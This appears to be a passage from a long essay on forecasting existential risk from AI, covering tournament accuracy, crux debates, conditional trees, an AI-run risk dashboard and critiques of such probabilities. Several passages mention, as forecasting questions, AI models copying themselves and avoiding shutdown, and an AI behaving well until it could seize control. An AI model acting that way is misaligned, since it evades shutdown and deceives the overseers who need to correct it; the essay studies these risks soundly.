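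Correcting the wording can't show what the panellists meant. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted treating it as a request for a probability. If most of the others did the same, the original sentence may have been closer to their beliefs than the corrected one. titotal recommended asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions about the panel's verdict, much as participants in the XPT gave their own forecasts and also predicted other people's.

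The distinction affects any P(doom) derived from LEAP. Its experts later gave a 10% chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 if progress to 2030 is rapid. Turning that into an unconditional estimate requires the probability of rapid progress. The rapid case would add 2.3 percentage points to the total if that probability is 23%, but only 0.4 if it is the 4% implied by Ines's view of the panel.

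## Near-term questions and smaller harms as tests

Participants in the XPT also forecast ordinary events with early deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including some on AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. If the best forecasters on these questions also tended to agree about extinction, that would be a reason to trust their estimate.

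### Thirty-eight questions with answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

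On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
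| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results are closely related, because a surprisingly good language model will do well on all of these tests. If we count them as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by about 2 or 4 to 1. That is still much stronger evidence than survival to 2100 would provide, though it concerns the speed of AI progress, not its danger.

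The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect specialists' usual enthusiasm for their own field.

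Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

The no-change rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) explains why this kind of success can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, so that the average wait is 50 years. Until it happens, a forecaster who correctly says 2% every year has a slightly worse record than one who says 0%. After 49 years without a catastrophe, the squared errors add up to about 0.02 for the 2% forecaster and zero for the other.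 If the catastrophe comes in year 50, the totals rise to 0.98 and 1.00, which gives the 2% forecaster the better record, but if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

### Accuracy and estimates of extinction

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

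This counts against a popular argument for the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is that people with better records give lower numbers. It counts equally against the claim that the most accurate forecasters in the tournament were the worried ones. It doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to extinction, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose skill and estimates of extinction have a true correlation of −0.3, and luck accounts for 70% of the variation in people's scores. The correlation between scores and estimates would then be

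−0.3 × √0.3 = −0.16

With 120 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.18 away from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study would probably have missed this one. It would probably have detected a true correlation of −0.8, which would show up as −0.44. The participants were also very similar in accuracy, which makes any link harder to detect.

The overall score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it may not reflect how much forecasters know about AI. The experts did better on the AI benchmarks, so it could be reasonable to give their views on AI more weight. But their expectation of faster AI progress explains only part of the gap between the two groups' extinction estimates. Conditional on artificial general intelligence by 2070, the superforecasters' median was still only 1%, compared with 6% for the AI experts.

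More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### A habit of underestimating AI

Forecasts outside the XPT also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the actual score was at the upper end of the range they had thought possible.

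In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. The comparison supports Todd's March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, though he found that he had underestimated the pace too.

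People who forecast AI capabilities well may not be as good at forecasting the other things that determine the risk. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The technical predictions mostly held up, including the shift from chatbots to AI agents, but most of those about politics and culture did not. P(doom) depends on both kinds, since estimating it requires judging whether governments will act in time and whether companies can control what they build, as well as how capable AI will become.

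There is little evidence on how accurately people forecast distant events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, cite a study by Tetlock in which experts beat simple base rates on some types of question 25 years ahead, but were much less accurate than they were on questions under two years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but calls extending track records to long horizons "an open problem".

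### Twenty-two people look for a crux

Researchers can ask what would change people's minds instead of who has been right so far. A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the larger risk. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a debate between sceptics and worried experts, mainly to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

The organisers chose eleven sceptics from the XPT who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped the organisers find eleven worried participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

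The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

In a survey at the end, the sceptics and the worried group each described the other's best arguments much as the other did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. The definition of catastrophe wasn't the main reason either. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, which would leave billions of survivors, the median probability was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the worried group.

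Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes each on, and four that they spent about an hour each on. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the implied probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

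The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The institute illustrates this question's effect with a sceptic and a worried participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Estimate in 2023 | If evaluators find these abilities | If they don't |
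|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| **Gap, in percentage points** | **22.7** | **30.3** | **19.2** |

Blake thought such a finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a joint probability of 22%, so the gap they should expect afterwards is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

The gap shrinks by about one point, or 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues report a fall of 1.22 points, probably because they calculated the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap.) If evaluators find these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael will grow. It shrinks on average only because Yael would worry less if evaluators had not found them by 2030.

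### Why no single question closes the gap

Anyone who expected the answer to a question to persuade them of the other side's view would already have moved towards that view. A sceptic who puts P(doom) at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that her estimate will be 1% or higher in 2030, since that alone would put her estimate above 0.1% today.

The answer to a question can bring two very different P(doom) estimates together if the forecasters expect different answers but agree about what each answer would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a sceptic at 1% and a worried forecaster at 40%. Both would move to about 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of an explosion, which the sceptic puts at 1% and the worried forecaster at 44%, so by 2030 they would agree almost completely.

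The real participants also disagreed about what the answers would mean. One sceptic, under the alias James, pointed out that evaluators might find only very weak forms of the abilities, and that this would probably lead people to tighten safeguards. Some worried participants agreed that such a finding could be good news, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities early.

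AI's progress in mathematics does little to settle the disagreement over P(doom). The median forecast for a yes by 2030 on a question about AI solving novel mathematical problems was 20% among the sceptics and 10% among the worried group. AI now solves open problems in mathematics, including famous ones. But by the participants' own forecasts, a yes would put the median sceptic's P(doom) at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median worried participant's at 20% instead of 24%. Faster economic growth and compulsory testing of AI models made no difference to the median participant's estimate in either group.

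Among questions resolving by 2030, each side expected to learn most from one about its own peers. For the sceptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. These may be sensible signals, since respected colleagues presumably change their minds for a reason, but the answers wouldn't include that reason.

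Most of the questions from the debate resolve by 2030, and we will then know which side forecast them better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it is still unclear how much the result should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

### Conditional trees

The 22 participants may have missed better cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to search for them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, first asking each for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They then asked for an event that was at least 10% likely and would significantly change that probability. Each event creates two branches, one where it happens and one where it doesn't, and the interviewer can ask for a later event on either branch, building a tree of conditional forecasts that leads to 2100.

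The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimates of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

To see how such an answer changes a belief, take an example from Rosenberg and colleagues. Alice gives a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 35% chance that, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28%. Her numbers imply how likely she thinks this behaviour is in each kind of future:

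P(behaviour, given catastrophe) = 0.35 × 0.28 / 0.20 = 49%

P(behaviour, given no catastrophe) = 0.35 × 0.72 / 0.80 = 31.5%

The behaviour is 1.56 times as likely in futures that end in catastrophe as in those that don't. If she sees the behaviour, she applies Bayes' rule and multiplies her odds by that ratio. Her odds rise from 0.25 (20% against 80%) to 0.39, a probability of 28%. If 2030 passes without the behaviour, the ratio is 51/68.5, or 0.74, so her odds fall to 0.19 and her probability to 15.7%.

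The value of information measures how much Alice expects to gain from learning the answer. It uses the logarithmic score, under which a forecaster who believes a probability *p* should expect a penalty of

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The penalty is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. Alice's expected penalty is 0.500 now. After she learns the answer, it will be *H*(28%) with probability 0.35 or *H*(15.7%) with probability 0.65, so the value of information is

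0.500 − (0.35 × 0.593 + 0.65 × 0.435) = 0.010

A perfect oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the whole 0.500. The question about self-copying AI is therefore worth about 2% as much as the oracle. That was about typical of the worried group's best questions in the 2023 debate, though it seems low for such dramatic news.

An event that would shock everyone can have very little value of information if nobody expects it. The median sceptic in the debate would have raised their P(doom) from 0.1% to 1.3% if two AI disasters occurred by 2030, the second deadlier than the first, but gave this only a 0.25% chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately, since a government might want to watch for them anyway.

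McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The best question overall, on whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and society would respond ineffectively, scored 6.3% of what an oracle would. Another, on whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, scored 3.6%. The best platform question scored 0.28%.

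This is useful advice for anyone writing forecasting questions, but only eight people rated the questions, often quickly and with very small probabilities. The measure also depends entirely on what forecasters say they would conclude. A high score means little if they misjudge what an event implies about the risk of extinction, or if they don't change their minds in 2030 as they predicted.

### The AIRO dashboard

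The most informative question in the study was about deaths short of extinction, which researchers can also forecast and count directly. On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters of different sizes. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it by contrasting expert forecasts with a 25% chance of human extinction within decades. It attributed that figure to Dario Amodei, but his 25% wasn't specifically for extinction and had no deadline.

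The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and allows only one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each week, every model does its own web research and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

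These were the first published forecasts, in which a catastrophe again kills at least 10% of humanity:

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). LEAP's human experts had given 2% a few months earlier. AIRO also covers disempowerment caused by AI, though that forecast will be hard to score.

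For lesser harms, the dashboard gives forecasts of the total damage from incidents such as cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and AI systems failing to act as intended. Deaths, illness or financial loss can each be enough to reach a given level of severity. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates a death with $2.2 million. A sufficiently costly computer failure could therefore reach that level without killing anyone.

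AIRO can also show how the forecasts depend on AI progress. In September, the models' median forecast for the top score on the capabilities index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the 0.47% estimate to about 0.67%.

Almost none of the risk falls in the period that will be scored first. The estimate for the first year is 0.01%, while the implied risk between 2031 and 2050 is about 0.29% a year, nearly thirty times as high. If no catastrophe happens in 2027, that will be very weak evidence for or against the 6%. The lesser harms are a better test because some will probably occur, which would let the models build a track record.

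### From small disasters to extinction

Records of small disasters can sometimes help to estimate the frequency of large ones. Earthquakes become rarer with size in a fairly regular way, so seismologists can use many small ones to estimate how often a region will have a big one. A similar estimate for AI might start with a hypothetical ten incidents a decade that each kill at least ten people, and assume that each tenfold increase in deaths makes incidents rarer by a constant factor. Going from ten deaths to all 8.2 billion people would take almost nine tenfold increases.

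| Each tenfold increase in deaths makes incidents | Implied chance of extinction per decade |
|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | 1 in 82 million |
| 5 times rarer | 1 in 170,000 |
| 3 times rarer | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2 times rarer | 1 in 48 |

Ten incidents are too few to show which row is right. If the estimated factor were 3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5 to 6, and the implied chance of extinction would range from about one in 800,000 to one in five. More incidents would narrow the interval, but nearly all of them would be small, so the estimate would still depend on the pattern holding for events hundreds of millions of times larger than the smallest ones counted.

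The pattern could overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction. If remote populations are as hard to reach as many XPT superforecasters thought, disasters that kill everyone could be far rarer than the pattern predicts. But if an AI able to kill a billion people could usually kill everyone else too, extinction could be nearly as likely as a billion deaths. The data can't settle this because they include no disasters of that size.

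Small and large disasters may also have different causes. LEAP's experts expected the first serious AI disaster to come from errors in infrastructure or from cyberattacks, while most accounts of extinction involve AI systems that pursue their own aims against human resistance. Better testing could make faulty software much rarer without affecting the danger from such systems. An AI system that planned to take control would also have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so a decade without serious incidents might be falsely reassuring.

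Small disasters could also prompt governments to impose protective rules, as some LEAP forecasters expected, and so lower the risk of extinction. Or they might show that AI was more dangerous and harder to control than anyone had thought. The worried group in the 2023 debate considered two increasingly deadly AI disasters in both a quick question and a longer one. The disasters would have raised the group's median estimate of existential catastrophe to 37% in the quick version and lowered it to 17% in the longer one. The sceptics' median rose both times. The groups were small, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it suggests that even people who had studied the subject for weeks had no settled view of what such disasters would mean for the risk.

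A count of AI accidents can't be converted into a probability of extinction, but accidents can test more specific claims. If AI causes several deadly failures and governments respond to each with effective rules, that would be some evidence for forecasters who said society would adapt. If governments do nothing, or their rules fail, that would be evidence for the pessimists.

### Whether AI forecasters can do better

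AIRO's case for trusting its models is based on their skill at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median.

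The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, compared this in *Not So Fast* to a race that the humans had left two years earlier. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from Good Judgment, adds that many of the questions are rich in data, which suits AI, and that developers can enter many systems.

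Forecasters can do well on questions from prediction platforms by staying near the market price, according to *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026). This is a more awkward problem for forecasts of extinction, which have no useful market price to stay near. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on the platform questions. By 11 August, 442 of its forecasters had done worse than the price. None had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

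Live contests support the claim that AI systems match human forecasters on ordinary questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters still beat the best bots by 20 points in a Metaculus comparison. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he had written that year that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but changed his mind after AI systems took five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup's August standings. He works with one of the competing companies.

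It is less clear whether this skill extends to other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. This matters for AIRO, which publishes forecasts that depend on how fast AI advances.

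Alexander argues that AI forecasters, like human ones, also underestimate the pace of AI. He gives the example that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. One example proves little, but it fits the pattern of the XPT, Steinhardt's experiment and Todd's review.

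A good score on ForecastBench is weak evidence that a model can forecast catastrophes, because scores on ordinary questions hardly penalise errors in very small probabilities. The models can also easily find LEAP's forecasts and well-known people's P(doom)s when they search the web, and may repeat them, so a similar figure from a model is not independent support for those estimates. AIRO's four models come from two companies and probably share many sources and tendencies, so their median is less informative than the median of four independent forecasts would be.

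Unlike human subjects, AI systems don't get tired, so researchers can ask one for thousands of small probabilities, in percentages and as "1 in X", and check whether the answers agree. Alexander describes another test, in which the institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can replay a game from the same saved position many times to see how often an outcome occurs, or change one thing and measure its effect. If an AI forecaster gave a rare collapse in the game a 1 in 1,000 chance, researchers could check that estimate by counting collapses over a few thousand replays.

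## Whether evidence can support the numbers, and whether policy should use them

Researchers can't replay the development of AI thousands of times and count how many runs end in collapse, as they can with a game of Freeciv. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should therefore give no weight to published probabilities of extinction from AI.

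### An 80% chance of aliens

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a government that bases policy on a forecast owes its citizens an explanation of the evidence. People would ask for the same before acting on a claim that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. The explanation is especially important when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others, as a restriction on releasing AI models openly might. A private company can act on a forecaster's hunch, but a state needs reasons it can explain when it limits people's freedom.

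They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count how often similar things have happened, calculate the answer from a reliable model of the process, or ask people to trust her judgement. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

### Why asteroids are easier

Counting and modelling both work for asteroids. An asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids this size. If none of those will hit us, only the other 5% matter, and the risk for the coming century falls to about 1 in 100,000. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) quotes a published figure of 1 in 120,000.

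Estimates of asteroid risk are solid for the chance of an impact but partly guesswork for the chance that it would cause extinction. Some scholars think people would survive even a ten-kilometre asteroid like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that nobody has a reliable way to estimate our chances of deflecting one.

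For AI, the uncertainty starts with what people will invent and how they will govern it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear way to model either mathematically. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, but those estimates are not evidence about whether people would lose control of it.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

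The longest relevant record is our own survival. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including ones nobody has thought of. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. For that to have had only a 10% chance of happening, *μ* would have to be

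ln(10) / 200,000 = 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year

The higher the extinction rate, the less likely we were to survive this long. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, our chance of surviving would have been one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain that the true rate is lower.

The first two rows of the table are their results, and the other two apply the same formula to newer dangers.

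| Record | Length | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving this long |
|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 |
| Humans with nuclear weapons | 81 years | 1 in 36 |
| Humans with ChatGPT and its successors | 4 years | 1 in 2.3 |

Four years of survival rule out almost no estimates of the extinction risk from today's AI, and none for systems that don't exist yet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their upper limit on yearly extinction risk covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. To show how far a new danger could exceed it, they cite John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If those odds were right and only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than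 four times their most cautious limit.

The record may also understate the risk of extinction, because only a species that survived can examine it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction rates had been very high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and would have a short history. Ours is long, so in their main model the bias weakens the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science could hardly have developed any sooner than it did, which they consider implausible.

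### Choosing a reference class

A set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate is called a reference class. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers. Philip Tetlock has argued that even an apparently unique event can belong to several classes: Greece's possible exit from the euro could be a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to do the same for AI. These are some of the results for a fifty-year period:

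| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species it drives extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Cars, medicines and other products | Share with a serious defect | 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
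| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The estimated probability that AI causes extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than 1,000-fold difference, depending on how one averages the classes. The estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control is higher, between 5% and 60%.

Past inventions provide little evidence about the probability that a new one will cause human extinction. Because none has done so, the estimate depends on how many count as threatening and on what the forecaster assumed beforehand. Freitas-Groff uses a standard starting assumption for someone who knows very little. Under this assumption, after *n* threatening inventions that did not cause extinction, the next one has a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) of causing it. That is 6.3% after seven inventions and 0.6% after eighty.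 Another standard assumption, that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, gives 11% and 1.2%.

People worried about AI often prefer to look at conflicts between unequal powers. Our ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction. After Europeans reached the Americas, epidemics killed about 90% of the indigenous population, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. These cases show that contact with a more powerful group can be disastrous even without a plan to exterminate anyone. But the epidemics have no obvious counterpart in AI, and about a tenth of the indigenous population survived. Looking only at famous disasters also leaves out the many species and peoples that have lived beside stronger neighbours for thousands of years.

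Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing reference classes that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must accept to reach a high or low number. That is a fair defence of the exercise, though not of any particular result. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from animal extinctions and the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things in dispute.

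### Models that run on guesses

A model doesn't help much if its inputs are guesses. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Two were estimates of the risk that experiments with modified influenza would start a global pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread, but one result was more than ten million times the other.

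Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out a simple model for AI. Doom requires that transformative AI arrives and takes control, and then that its goals either conflict with ours from the start or drift away later without correction. If someone with no idea gives each of these four steps 50%, the result is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 19%

This is close to several well-known estimates but contains no information about AI. Recht (2026) warns in *The Doom Franchise* that computer models give such forecasts an "illusory objectivity". His example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s simulation that added charts and numbers to predictions of collapse from overpopulation.

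Even plentiful data can mislead when extrapolated far beyond the range they cover. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular pattern, and extended that pattern to the death of everyone on Earth. This gave a 3 in a billion chance over fifty years, which titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The data cover about three tenfold increases in deaths, and reaching extinction requires another seven. The pattern's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven tenfold increases, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

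Beard and colleagues found no single best method, but favoured structured ways of questioning experts, such as the Delphi technique, over the looser methods behind many popular figures. They also complained that researchers keep citing weak estimates when better ones exist. For AI, though, even a well-run panel needs evidence on which to base its answers.

### When only judgement is left

Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", citing the wide spread of answers among the XPT's AI experts. Cosmos Institute compares AI researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison shows that credentials alone are no reason to believe any one of the answers, though it is a little unfair because cardiologists have seen thousands of earlier patients.

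Habits such as avoiding extreme probabilities and staying close to expert opinion can lead people to agree on an estimate that is far off. In an example from titotal, a man named Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. Wanting to be humble, he avoids claiming 99% confidence that it won't happen, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. If Ed were a respected expert, others might treat his 5% as the moderate view and stay near it.

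An ordinary track record hardly shows whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different questions, telling them apart takes about 100 million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

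That claim is too strong. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores are identical on every event above 1%, so most of the luck cancels out when they are compared. About 100,000 questions are then enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so long shots among them affect the comparison. The other argument, that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, is more persuasive.

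### What explicit numbers are good for

A product manager at Metaculus defended the numbers in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She pointed out that they make claims about the risk themselves when they write of policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". She argued that people interpret such words very differently, whereas a number makes disagreement visible.

Her own example shows this better than she intended. One person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. The first person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The chance of an attack followed by existential catastrophe is then 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total estimate. We can tell that these beliefs contradict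 each other only because they are stated as numbers. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the person had called the risk "negligible" and promised to be "more concerned" after an attack.

She also values numbers for tracking change. In mid-December 2021, *Foreign Policy* wrote that Russia "probably" wouldn't move on Ukraine, while Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion a 34% chance. They raised this to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on the 24th. A reader of the news would have struggled to get such a clear picture from the conflicting reports. But that question was settled within weeks, on evidence such as troop movements. For extinction, people can use numbers to expose contradictions and record changes of mind, but not to find out who was right. There has been little support so far for the hope that short-run accuracy will identify the right people, since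 accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to estimates of extinction.

### An unknown risk is not a zero risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and expect such restrictions to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions raise it. The reader accepted their proposal to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to help if the risk is high, too.

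Their answer is that the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. They therefore discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out why forecasters might underestimate it. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A government that follows it is still choosing to risk doing too little rather than limit freedom unnecessarily.

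Others reject the whole subject as speculation. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to predict that AI will probably surpass humans by 2030. She argues that nobody can say which operations a machine would perform to build something smarter than us. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that this argument "proves too much", because it would count equally against predicting any invention before someone knows how to make it.

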